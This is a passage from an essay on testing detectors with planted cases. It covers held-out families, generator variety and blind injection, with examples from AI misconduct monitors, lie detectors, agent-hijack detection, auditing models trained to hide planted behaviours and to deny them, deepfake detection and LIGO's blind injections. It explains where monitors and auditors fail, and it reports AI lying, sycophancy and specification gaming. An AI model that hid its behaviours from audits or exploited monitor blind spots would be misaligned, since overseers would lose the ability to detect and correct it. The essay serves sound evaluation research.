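After tuning, the monitor missed more specification gaming in code, but its false alarms on the same kind of task fell from 35% to 7%, so it had mostly become less likely to flag anything. Balanced accuracy rose by 3.5 points on both held-out families, compared with 13 to 43 points on the families in the training data, so tuning helped very little with unfamiliar misconduct but, by this measure, did no harm.

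Training on a single family could shift the threshold drastically in either direction, as it did for two monitors that were both close to guessing when tested on specification gaming in code. The one trained only on safety violations in code missed 86% of the gaming. The one trained only on sycophancy in question answering missed 7% but also flagged 89% of the innocent solutions.

### How many families are enough

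Suppose a developer holds out five families drawn at random from a large collection, and the detector catches all five. The developer needs to define "catching" a family in advance, for example as flagging at least 80% of its cases at a given false positive rate. If the detector catches a share p of the families in the collection, the chance that it catches all five is p⁵, which is below 5% whenever p is less than 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.55. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the detector catches at least about 55% of the families in the collection.

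The bound rises slowly. If the detector misses no families, the bound is 74% with 10 families and 86% with 20. Reaching 95% takes 59 families (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, rounded up), or 93 if the detector misses one. With five families, one miss drops the bound to 34%.

More cases per family don't help much, because they only make the result for each family more certain. Fomin's results show how misleading it can be to treat each case as an independent observation. Six of the datasets consisted entirely of attacks, about 23,000 in total. Under that assumption, the margin of error on the share flagged would be under one percentage point. But when Fomin held these datasets out, the detector flagged 43% of the attacks in one and 99% in another. The average over the six is 73%, and a standard 95% interval that treats each dataset as one observation runs from about 51% to 95%.

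Even this interval isn't exact when the developer rotates the families, because the training sets overlap and the results aren't independent. Each rotation also produces a different detector, so the results describe the tuning procedure rather than any one detector. The developer will probably release a version tuned on all the families, which leaves no held-out family to test it on.

Most studies have held out so few families that even good results on every test wouldn't have shown that a detector works on nearly all families. Hopkins and colleagues held out six settings at a time, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* held out one kind of misconduct in two kinds of task. Tests this small can still show that a detector fails on some families, because one missed family is enough to show that.

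### Families with a common ancestor

The calculation assumes that the families are drawn independently. Families often share a source, and when they do, holding one out leaves related families in the training set.

In Fomin's data, AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, and their prompts produce similar activations. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, the detector reached 71.1% accuracy on the pair. When Fomin held out both together, accuracy fell to 44.6%. But for jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in documents, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point more than holding out single datasets. On one dataset, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the rest of its category was also removed from training. A shared label is therefore a poor guide to whether two families are related in ways that affect the detector. Fomin merged two datasets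 that used an identical system prompt, and warns that the test understates the gap when datasets share a methodology.

Cooney and colleagues' 13 trained models could count as 13 families, seven or one, depending on the reason for counting. They cover seven hidden behaviours, most of them trained into two versions of the same base model. All 13 went through one pipeline, in which one language model wrote the training questions and another edited the answers. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that go rogue, built its test set of 216 records from incident templates that its developers hadn't used to write detection rules. This keeps the templates separate, but any patterns introduced by the model or program that filled them in would still appear in both the test records and those used to write the rules.

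It helps to have independent teams make the planted cases. Nine separate teams produced the datasets for Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest to build lie detectors, and the organisers rank entries by average AUROC over test sets that contestants don't see. The teams still worked from one definition of a lie, a statement the model believes is false, with belief measured by whether the model answers consistently.

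EleutherAI, a research group that entered the contest, suspects that the lies in most of the datasets concerned general knowledge, so that a detector could do well by checking facts. Its own entry worked largely this way, using a small language model that answered the question itself and compared its answer with the one given.

EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired each with the same apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 and true for the rest, so judges could not use its wording to tell the two groups apart. Three judge models still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently because they tended to know the same things as the model they were judging. When there was no outside fact to check the denial against, the judges performed at chance. A detector that relies on shared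 knowledge could pass tests on any number of held-out families of trivia lies and still fail completely when a model lies about its own goals.

### Where to draw the boundary

A tester can group the same cases by author, task, tool or type of attack, and the choice of grouping can determine the result. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) compared several groupings for detectors that check logs of an AI agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken control. Holding out whole tasks reduced the detectors' performance only slightly, while holding out tools reduced it a lot. When fewer than about half the tool calls in the test involved familiar tools, detectors that had ranked higher fell below ones that had ranked lower.

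Part of the reason was that one detector had a special input for "unknown tool", but every tool in its training data was known, so training never set that input to anything useful. Randomly replacing some tool names with the "unknown" marker during training removed that detector's contribution to the reversal. A test that held out tasks would not have exposed the fault.

Abbasi and colleagues ran the broadest test, holding out an entire benchmark. They trained detectors on one collection of synthetic agent logs and tested them on recorded runs from another. AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing, although one type of detector reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second collection. A prompted language model, which they had not trained on either collection, scored 0.930. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false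 under the decision rule its makers released.

The right boundary depends on the detector's inputs and what will change in use. Abbasi and colleagues mention another study of detectors for tool-using agents, in which a random split inflated AUROC by up to 25.8 points compared with holding out tasks, because features such as tool names and response lengths identified particular tasks. A company should hold out tools if its agents keep getting new ones, or attacks if it expects new kinds. A tester who isn't sure can report results for several boundaries, which is more honest than choosing the one with the best score.

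Holding out a whole family of attacks doesn't always make a detector's performance collapse. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions, sorted the attacks into seven groups using a published list of threats, and held out one group at a time. They report that their detectors generalised to the unseen groups and to a different agent program. Their simpler detectors used counts, such as how often the agent's tools opened a file or contacted the network, and ignored names and the text of the session. That probably left fewer quirks of the planted attacks for them to learn, although all the attacks in the main collection still came from one research team and ran on one agent.

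### A held-out family works once

Once a developer changes a detector because of its result on a held-out family, that family becomes a tuning family. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests software for finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers, reports that some of the 12 agent episodes in its test had exposed errors in the detector, and that the developers used those episodes to correct it. The study says that its figures overstate the detector's performance, partly for this reason.

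A test on a few held-out families can be reused far fewer times than a test on thousands of held-out cases. By Dwork and colleagues' counting argument, each earlier pass-or-fail answer can at most double the chance of a misleading result. This does little harm with thousands of cases, but with five families the chance starts at 5%. One earlier answer raises the limit to 10%, and five raise it above 100%, so the argument no longer gives any guarantee.

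Contestants in *Aletheia's Quest* could submit a detector every 30 minutes and see its score on two validation sets. EleutherAI had made 26 submissions by the end of the second week. It found that two versions near the top of the leaderboard could differ by a few thousandths of AUROC and still behave very differently on a kind of deception that was new to both. It had also tried more than ten simple detectors that read the model's activations. These often looked promising on development data, then dropped towards chance on a held-out set or scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

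It responded by assembling 28 more sets of examples, 6,168 cases in total, to check for robustness. The same rule applies to these sets, so a team that used them to choose its final detector would need another set to measure how good the detector was. The contest's hidden test sets serve that purpose, as long as nobody can revise an entry after seeing its result.

### Families that people invented

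The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the families are drawn at random. A developer can draw five families at random from a list of 50, but the 55% bound then applies only to the families on that list. Because a person chose what to list, no calculation can extend the bound to the families that occur naturally.

Testers also tend to leave out certain kinds of families. *AutoMonitor-Bench* kept only the specification gaming that experts could clearly distinguish from incompetence, which excludes the ambiguous cases a monitor would encounter in use. Cooney and colleagues describe a circular problem in testing lie detectors. To include a lie in a test, the tester has to show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a way of detecting the lie. The test therefore includes only lies that some method can detect.

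The verification method can also favour one kind of detector. Cooney and colleagues verified their models' hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. A language model that judged the same reasoning scored 0.82, far above the other detectors. The researchers attribute part of its lead to the verification method, which would have excluded any model that also hid its beliefs in its reasoning.

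Testers can look for harder families by having a red team try to invent lies that the detector will miss. Cooney and colleagues describe this as a standard response to the lack of real examples. Families chosen to defeat a detector aren't a random sample either, so the figure of 59 doesn't apply to them. If the detector catches them all, the strength of the evidence depends on how capable the red team was and how hard it tried.

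## Whether more varied planted cases help

Holding out families shows how much a detector relies on its generators, but it doesn't reduce that reliance. A common proposal for reducing it is to tune on planted cases from many very different generators, so that the detector gains little from learning any single artefact.

### The argument from mixed artefacts

In the earlier example, a detector picked up the real signal in 60% of positives. The generator left an artefact in 90% of planted cases, and adding a rule that flagged the artefact raised the recovery rate from 60% to 96%. If the planted cases came in equal shares from ten generators, each leaving a different artefact in 90% of its cases, a rule for one artefact could help with only a tenth of the cases. It would raise the recovery rate by 3.6 points instead of 36. Detecting the real signal would still recover 60% of the planted cases,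 because the signal is equally common in every generator's cases.

A detector could learn all ten rules and get back to 96%, but each rule would also flag some ordinary cases. If each one flags 0.5% of them, ten rules add about 5 percentage points to the false positive rate, and a developer who can tolerate only one extra point could use just two. With 1,000 generators and 2,000 planted cases, a rule for one generator's artefact would catch less than one extra case on average, so a developer would have little reason to add it and training would do little to reinforce it.

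This argument assumes that the generators leave different artefacts. If all ten leave the same one, the rule is worth 36 points again. The argument also assumes that the detector can find the real signal, because a faint signal is no easier to detect when artefacts are less useful.

### Image detectors trained on thousands of generators

In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) tested the proposal on detectors of AI-made images. They downloaded 4,763 image generators from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and made about 400 images with each. All of these generators apparently use latent diffusion, which starts from random noise in a compressed form of the image and removes the noise step by step. Many are adaptations of a single model, Stable Diffusion.

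Park and Owens trained each detector on 100,000 images drawn from 3 to 3,333 of these generators. Performance rose steadily with the number of generators and began to flatten beyond about 1,000. It also rose on images from designs missing from the training data, such as GANs, in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones.

Park and Owens also varied the number of training images. Detectors trained on 1,000 randomly chosen generators beat detectors trained on 10 popular ones at every training-set size, and adding images beyond about 27,000 made little difference. Their best detector, trained on 2.7 million generated images and as many real ones, was 89.2% accurate on 21 generators it hadn't seen. They consider such error rates too high for many critical uses.

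Another comparison suggests that a few dissimilar generators can help as much as thousands of similar ones. Park and Owens picked 19 generators by hand, covering several designs. On images from commercial generators, a detector trained on these 19 did about as well as one trained on the 4,763 downloaded ones, with fewer than half as many training images. Training on both sets worked better still.

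Huang, Mao and Qian (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, ran a similar experiment on fake speech. With the total fixed at 40,000 fake recordings, they got the best overall results by taking 2,500 from each of 16 generators. The extra generators mostly improved accuracy at a fixed threshold. They had a less consistent effect on the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. That measure reflects how well the scores separate real speech from fake. Park and Owens also found that adding generators improved accuracy more than it improved ranking. If a detector will be used at one fixed threshold, AUROC therefore understates the benefit of variety.

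### Fakes found in circulation

Park and Owens made most of their test images themselves, so their results are better evidence about the family term than about natural cases. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected natural cases from social media and from TrueMedia.org, a free service where journalists and others could check suspicious media. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, both real and fake, that people flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-made.

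Nine open-source detectors scored AUROCs of 0.43 to 0.63 on this collection, down from 0.87 to 1.00 on their original test sets. The material was probably harder than average, because people often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves, but Chandra and colleagues left out anything their own analysts couldn't classify.

These results are consistent with the argument for variety, but they don't test it. Two of the three image detectors were trained on images from a single generator, a GAN called ProGAN. They were also several years older than the fakes they had to catch, so we can't tell how much a wider choice of generators from the same period would have helped.

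Training on natural cases did help. After Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned the detectors on 60% of the collection, the best ones reached AUROCs of 0.82 for video, 0.92 for audio and 0.73 for images on the rest. The test items came from the same year and the same collection, so these figures may overstate how well the detectors would do on later fakes. The audio figure is also less reliable because the labelling favoured recordings that detectors can catch. When the analysts couldn't trace a recording's source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors also flagged it.

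Many of the remaining errors had little to do with which generator made the fake. Even the fine-tuned audio detectors were about 18% less accurate and missed more fakes when music played in the background. People who make deepfakes often add music. A developer could plant fakes from thousands of speech generators without including any that have music.

A long list of generators can also contain less variety than it seems. ScaleDF, a collection of face images, includes 8.8 million fakes made by 102 methods. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) describes a detector trained on none of these fakes. It was trained instead on 25,000 real images from the collection and 25,000 simple imitations of deepfakes, made by blending a face with an altered copy of itself. Its mean AUROC was 0.913, higher than that of leading detectors trained on a standard set of deepfakes. Since training on one kind of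 imitation worked this well, many face-faking methods probably leave the same trace, a seam where the software blended one image into another.

That seam is a useful clue as long as the fakes in circulation have it, but video that a model generates from scratch may not. Two of the video detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested were on average 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from such models, though the drop may have happened because those videos were unfamiliar to the detectors in other ways.

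### Planting a behaviour in a language model

Researchers often test methods of auditing language models by training a bad behaviour into a model and seeing whether an auditor can find it. The planted case is then a whole model, and the generator is the training procedure.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied this procedure in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and planted each in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others on synthetic documents, 40,000 for each behaviour, that described evaluations in which the model had behaved that way.

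The models often confessed to their planted behaviours when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using one of two methods. The first was to fine-tune them on conversations from which another model had removed the confession. The second, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

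The auditor was an AI agent that questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and simple fine-tuning, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained to have the same behaviours with conversations and KTO.

The training method also affected which tools seemed useful. On the easiest group of models, tools that read or alter a model's activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three to four points. A tool that had the model continue unformatted text from many openings found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one kind of training could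 create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models.

Tuning may explain part of this. The researchers refined their tools on 12 of the models, none of which was trained with KTO, so the KTO models were in effect a held-out family. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the text-continuation tool still found 82.6% of the behaviours in models trained with documents and KTO.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports an artefact common to many planted models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 models. They had trained 20 of these to believe false facts, and other researchers had trained the rest to give harmful advice, love cats or keep a word secret. They ran each altered model and its original on ordinary web text unrelated to the training, then subtracted the original's activations from the altered model's. The difference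 over the first few words revealed the subject of the training. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, it translated into words such as "culinary".

An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Minder and colleagues attribute the effect to content shared by every training example, which a model can fit by keeping that subject active all the time.

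The 33 models had very different behaviours, but all had learned them from narrow training data, so adding more behaviours trained the same way would not have removed the trace. An auditing tool that relied on the trace could pass a test on any held-out model from the set. It would probably fail on a model that had learned a bad behaviour during broad training, since Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training.

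Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, and one unrelated text for every ten documents was enough to weaken it substantially. But some models then absorbed the false facts less well, so a developer who removes the trace this way may also weaken the behaviour the auditor is supposed to find.

This may partly explain why the models in *AuditBench* trained on conversations were harder to audit than those trained on documents. Half the training conversations were ordinary ones without the planted behaviour, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues mention no such mixing for the documents. However, conversations and documents also differ in many other ways.

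### What has to vary

Adding more cases from the same generators stops helping fairly soon, as Park and Owens found with images. Adding more generators helps for longer, but how much depends on how closely related the generators are.

Suppose a tester estimates R₂, a detector's average recovery rate over all reasonable generators, by measuring the rate on n of them. If the results for any two generators have a correlation of ρ, the estimate is only as precise as one from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent generators, according to a standard formula for correlated measurements. With ρ = 0.05, 4,763 generators are worth about 20 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above 20. The value of 0.05 is only an illustration, and the formula concerns testing rather than training, but it shows how a weak correlation could make thousands of generators no more useful than 19 well-chosen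 ones.

Two failures described earlier show the limits of variety. Training lie detectors on several types of lie together did not help them detect new types, and gemma-3 missed most of its own arithmetic errors even though its generator could reproduce nearly all of them.

The arithmetic failure is easier to explain. The planted errors all came at random steps, unlike the model's own errors, and making them more varied would not have changed that.

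The lie detectors' results are more puzzling, because their 12 settings differed a great deal. Six settings may have been too few to stop the detectors from relying on artefacts, given that Park and Owens saw improvement up to about 1,000 generators. Or the lies may have shared too little that a detector could find in a transcript. AI-made images all come from neural networks, which may leave some trace in the pixels whatever the images depict. A false claim about a chess move and a publicist's evasion may have nothing in common except that the speaker knows better. If that knowledge leaves no trace in the text, no mixture of settings would help a detector that sees only the text. The monitors tuned on STRIDE or Gloom may have had a similar problem, since they levelled off at similar scores even though the two generators differed.

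Developers can also vary the negatives, which the argument from mixed artefacts leaves out. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, adding sources of real speech consistently lowered the equal error rate, unlike adding generators. They suggest that a detector exposed to many kinds of real speech learns better what real speech is like. However, accuracy at the fixed threshold sometimes fell. The blending detector also learned from 50 kinds of real images, but its developers' results don't show how much that variety contributed.

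A developer with a limited budget would probably do best with a moderate number of generators that rest on different assumptions, along with varied negatives. For an AI monitor, that might mean some transcripts written by people, some by models from different companies and some produced by agents running real code. But every generator used for tuning leaves one fewer for the final test, so the developer should set some aside at the start.

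### False alarms and dilution

Adding generators can also make a detector worse. Qin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes*, trained detectors on 8,000 real and 8,000 generated images, increasing the number of generators from one to eight. Accuracy fell as they added generators.

They explain this with the law of total variance. The variance of a mixed set of fakes is the average variance within each generator's images plus the variance between the generators' averages. Adding generators increases the second part, while the variance of real images stays the same. The fakes then overlap more with the real images, and a simple boundary between the two misclassifies more of both.

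The apparent conflict with Park and Owens probably arises because the two experiments measured different things. Park and Owens tested all their detectors on the same images, while Qin and colleagues appear to have validated each detector on the mixture it had trained on, so their test became harder as the training set became more varied. The detector's design matters too. Both studies found that detectors did worse when training changed only a classifier on top of a frozen, pretrained image model. *D³* (2024) compared several designs trained on one to eight generators, and some that fitted a familiar generator very well did poorly on 12 unseen ones.

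A large new batch of planted cases can also crowd out more useful ones. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports that its detector's AUROC on deepfakes fell by 4.9% after about 14 million ScaleDF images were added to a training set of 2.3 million face images, even though the additions came from a collection with 102 methods. The paper concludes that the proportions, quality and fit of the data matter more than the amount.

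One remedy is to limit how much each generator contributes. Huang and colleagues pooled 12 speech datasets, about 6,400 hours, and got an average equal error rate of 3.29%. When they kept at most 500 fake recordings for each combination of generator and source, the pool shrank to about 200 hours and the error rate fell to 2.77%. Using all the data but weighting the combinations more equally lowered the error rate to 2.34%.

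Equal shares aren't always best, though. Nagarajan and Messenger (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem*, trained a neural network called Sage to find gravitational waves from merging black holes. Both the training and the test signals were simulations added to detector noise. Light black holes produce longer signals than heavy ones. Developers commonly draw both masses evenly from 7 to 50 times the mass of the Sun, but then only 4.6% of the signals last more than four seconds and 0.22% more than eight. With so few long signals in its training data, the network learns to detect them less well.

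Nagarajan and Messenger tried rebalancing the masses to include more long signals. They also varied the noise by adjusting its strength at each frequency to match spectra recorded at other times. The table compares four versions of Sage with PyCBC, a conventional search that matches the data against a bank of predicted signals.

| Search | Training masses | Source of extra noise spectra | Found at 10 false alarms a month | Found at 1 false alarm a month |
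|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage, Limited | even | training period | 4,731 | 3,306 |
| Sage, Broad | even | test period | 4,760 | 4,290 |
| Sage, Metric | rebalanced | test period | 4,179 | 2,316 |
| Sage, Annealed | even, then rebalanced | test period | 4,280 | 3,341 |
| PyCBC | not applicable | not applicable | 4,364 | 3,857 |

In simulated noise without glitches, a network trained on the rebalanced masses performed about as well as PyCBC on both light and heavy mergers. In real noise, rebalancing cut the number of mergers found at a rate of one false alarm a month from 4,290 to 2,316. Nagarajan and Messenger attribute this to the smaller share of heavy mergers in training, which left the network worse at rejecting noise. Training that started with even masses and gradually shifted to the rebalanced ones recovered about half the loss.

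Rebalancing reduced the number of mergers detected by 581 at ten false alarms a month, compared with 1,974 at the stricter threshold. A developer who tested only at the looser threshold would have missed most of that loss. They would also have missed most of the gain from the extra noise spectra, which added 29 mergers at the looser threshold and 984 at the stricter one.

That gain of 984 needs a serious qualification, because the spectra came from the month of data used for the test. Without them, Sage found 14% fewer mergers than PyCBC instead of 11% more. Nagarajan and Messenger also chose among five saved versions of each network by counting how many test signals each one found, though choosing among only five probably added little. Some of the gain still seems to come from variety itself. The Broad network was also better than the Limited one at separating a simulated merger from noise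 recorded during the training period, where the spectra from the test month gave it no direct advantage. That check used only one merger, at a fixed signal strength.

The usual score in this field can hide which mergers a network misses. It converts detections into a distance and gives more weight to mergers with a high chirp mass, a combination of the two objects' masses that largely determines how long the signal lasts. A merger with three times the chirp mass counts about 16 times as much. At one false alarm a month, the Limited network beat PyCBC on this score while finding 551 fewer mergers. Nagarajan and Messenger also warn that optimising a search for a known set of test signals may make it less sensitive to the real population, whose masses nobody knows in advance.

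## Blind injection: hiding the planted cases from the people being tested

People who know a case is a test may treat it differently. They can check it twice, pass it to their most experienced colleague, or adjust a threshold until the detector catches it. Varied generators and held-out families don't prevent this, because the people running the detector may still know which cases are planted. Blind injection hides that information from them, as the covert airport tests did.

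### Who is kept in the dark, and about what

Developers who might tune the detector to the planted cases mustn't learn which ones those are until they have fixed its settings. If analysts decide which alarms to believe, they mustn't find out until they have committed to their decisions. An outside laboratory shouldn't know that a sample is a test at all, so the sample has to come from an ordinary customer with an ordinary label.

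*Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) reports a blind test of 13 laboratories that analysed urine for 262 methadone clinics. The US Centers for Disease Control had the clinics send in prepared samples as though they came from patients. The laboratories' error rates on positive samples ranged from 11% to 94% for barbiturates, from 19% to 100% for amphetamines and from 5% to 100% for morphine. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests. A comparison of open and blind results supports that conclusion only if both sets of samples contain similar amounts of each drug.

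The organisers of a blind test also have to decide what to hide. LIGO, a pair of American observatories that search for gravitational waves, made its first plan for such a test in 2007. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *Blind Injection*, a set of slides from that year, a small committee would choose the imaginary source's distance, position, masses and spin at random within limits. The number of injections would also be random, with an average of one over the rest of the observing run. That gave a 37% chance of no injection, 37% of one and 18% of two. Outside the committee, only LIGO's director would have the details.

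It is important that the number of planted signals can be zero, because analysts who know that a signal is there can keep searching until they find something, and they risk little by announcing it. If there may be nothing to find, they have to take false alarms seriously.

Natural signals were probably much rarer than planted ones, a weakness in the plan that no choice of numbers could fix. If analysts expect one injection and 0.01 natural signals in a run, a candidate that is definitely one or the other has a 99% chance of being planted (1/1.01). So the exercise depended on analysts treating every candidate as though it might be real, whatever they privately believed.

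### A first attempt in 2007

The committee planted two signals that counted, a short burst and a simulated merger of two compact objects. The merger fell within 30 to 40 minutes of strong ground motion at the Livingston observatory in Louisiana, caused by earthquakes near Sumatra. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) explains that the search excluded such periods from its main list of candidates, so the list didn't include the planted merger.

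Analysts also kept a second list for loud events in some of the excluded periods. The organisers revealed the details after the analysts had produced the main list but before they had looked at the second. When they did look, the planted merger stood out as louder than anything noise would be expected to produce in 14 years. They wrote that without the injection they would probably have pursued the candidate and dismissed the earthquakes as its cause, which may be true, but they already knew the merger was planted when they wrote this.

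*All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) reports that a program called Coherent WaveBurst found one event, the burst, which noise would imitate about once in 43 years. A second program, Omega, rejected it. The team had set all its thresholds using simulated signals and scrambled data before looking at the real data, so neither result came from adjusting a program to this event.

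### The Big Dog

LIGO and Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, tried again during their 2009–10 run. *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, an account in the magazine Nautilus by two participants, Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, says that about five people had authority to inject signals. Even many senior managers didn't know what this group had done. Analysts knew only that there might be a small number of injections, perhaps none.

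The injectors used a varying magnetic field to push the mirrors whose positions the detectors measure. The planted signal therefore passed through the instrument and all the software, as a natural one would. It also left a record in data channels that everyone else had promised not to read. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, carried the details of the injection in an envelope in his pocket for more than six months.

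On 16 September 2010, an automatic alert woke Kanner at 2:40 a.m. The plots showed a "chirp", the rising tone expected from two objects spiralling together. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed it by phone for about half an hour and then had robotic telescopes look for a flash of light. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they named it the Big Dog.

The next job was to work out how often noise alone would produce something similar. Analysts can't switch off gravitational waves to record pure noise, so they shift one detector's data in time relative to the other's. If the shift is longer than a wave would take to travel between the sites, any match between the detectors must be an accident. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) gives the steps:

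1. The usual 100 shifts produced no accident as loud as the candidate, but they covered so little time that the team could say only that noise would do this less than once in 23 years.
2. The team then tried every possible multiple of a five-second shift on four months of data, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise.
3. Five accidents were at least as loud as the candidate, a rate of one in 40,000 years.
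4. The team had searched three ranges of mass and two combinations of detectors, which gave noise six chances to produce a candidate. Multiplying the rate by six gives about one in 7,000 years.

All five accidents paired the candidate's own signal at the Hanford observatory, in Washington state, with unrelated noise at Livingston. When the team left out eight seconds around the event, no accident was as loud as the candidate. The team kept those seconds to be cautious, because it couldn't assume the signal was real while calculating whether it was. Over the 0.47 years of data in the search, a rate of one in 7,000 years corresponds to a probability of about 7 in 100,000.

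Other teams checked seismometers, microphones, magnetometers, radio receivers and a cosmic ray detector for an earthly cause, and found nothing that could explain the event. Livingston had recorded a loud glitch nine seconds before the end of the signal, but the signal had swept through the detector's sensitive range in under four seconds, so the two didn't overlap. The telescopes found no afterglow.

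The collaborations wrote a discovery paper, and hundreds of members argued over its wording. Some wanted to claim a detection and others only evidence. They settled on the title "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves from a Black ...". A separate committee reviewed the work. On 14 March 2011, about 300 people met in Arcadia, California, and another 100 joined by video. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, they voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. Marx then opened the envelope and told them the signal had been planted.

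The exercise was a good test of how the collaborations would make the decision, but it gave very little information about how many natural signals they would find. One success out of one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a recovery rate as low as 5%. The signal was also fairly strong, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 at Hanford and 10 at Livingston. Astronomers usually assume that 8 in each detector is enough for a candidate.

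### Programs that missed it

The figure of one in 7,000 years comes from the search that compared the data with predicted signals from merging objects. Other programs did much worse on the same event, according to Hayama's Japanese-language slides, *Blind Injection Studies in LVC* (端山, 2011).

Coherent WaveBurst, which looks for bursts without assuming a particular shape, had flagged the event within minutes. But its full analysis estimated that noise would produce such an event once every 3.27 years. The team required a rate of no more than once in eight years, so the burst search officially reported no detection.

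The glitch at Livingston caused two other methods to miss the signal. Omega, the program that had not passed the planted burst in 2007, picked up the glitch instead of the signal nine seconds later. A method that searched for correlations between Hanford and Livingston included the glitch in its estimate of normal noise, which hid the signal. When analysts ran Omega on the moment of the signal, the chirp was clearly visible. In an open test, somebody might well have given Omega that moment from the start and recorded a success.

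### The injectors' mistake

When the analysts compared their results with the contents of the envelope, they found that the planted signal represented a neutron star merging with a black hole, not the two black holes they had reported. The source's intended location was also nowhere near Canis Major.

The injectors had caused the errors by using old software. It inverted the sign of the signal in one detector's data stream, which moved the apparent source to another part of the sky. It also used an outdated waveform formula, less precise than the one in the analysis, which distorted the mass estimates. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration says the team worked this out within hours, and that the analysis easily recovered the right values once it allowed for both mistakes.

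These were artefacts in the strict sense, since old code would not invert a natural signal in one detector. They didn't prevent the detection, because the main search filtered each detector's data separately and then compared the arrival times and best-fitting masses, which don't depend on the signal's sign. The inversion did affect locating the source, which depends on how the signals in different detectors fit together.

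Months of expert scrutiny hadn't exposed either mistake. If the injectors hadn't found them, the analysts might have altered a good method for locating sources until it put the Big Dog at the position given in the envelope. The altered method would then have mislocated natural signals.

### Seven hidden signals

*The NINJA-2 project* (Aasi, Abbott and colleagues, 2014) describes a blind test run to prepare for a more sensitive generation of detectors. The organisers took two months of real noise from LIGO and Virgo and rescaled it to the sensitivity they expected in 2015 and 2016, keeping the glitches. They then added seven simulated black hole mergers. The analysts knew that there were hidden signals, but not how many, when they occurred or what kinds of black hole produced them. They had to use the programs from the last observing run without changing or retuning them.

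The project also guarded against the inverse crime. Eight research groups had supplied the simulated signals by solving Einstein's equations numerically for the last orbits and the collision. The main search compared the data with signals from approximate formulas, which nobody had adjusted to match these simulations.

The main search found six of the seven. Each was louder than all the background events, so Aasi and colleagues could give only upper limits on the false alarm rate, between one in 5,000 and one in 40,000 years. Coherent WaveBurst found one, with a false alarm rate of one in 47 years.

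The main search missed the weakest signal, which had a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.8, while the others ranged from 14.1 to 23.9. The black holes in that simulation were also spinning fast in the direction opposite to their orbit, and the search had only looked for black holes without spin. Aasi and colleagues give both as reasons for the miss. One miss isn't enough to tell whether the search would have found a stronger signal with the same spin, or an equally weak one without it.

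Six out of seven is 86%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to nearly 100%. The organisers had also chosen the seven to cover a wide range of masses and spins, so their mix didn't represent any natural population. To measure sensitivity properly, the team added about 42,000 simulated signals for each of 60 simulated mergers, roughly 2.5 million in total. They did this openly, as the Kepler space telescope team did with simulated planets. These larger tests provided evidence that including spin would help the search find more mergers.

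A few blind injections can test whether people will notice an unexpected signal, believe it and follow their own procedures. Measuring a rate takes thousands of cases, and no team can spend six months on each, so open injection suits that task better. It does little harm if a program processes every case in the same way and nobody changes the program in response.

Researchers can still end up using a single blind injection to estimate a search program's sensitivity. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) report that a modern program would detect about 55 times as many signals as the one that found the Big Dog, at a threshold of one false alarm in 7,000 years. No one had measured the older program's sensitivity at that threshold, so they inferred it from the Big Dog alone.

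### Salting the data

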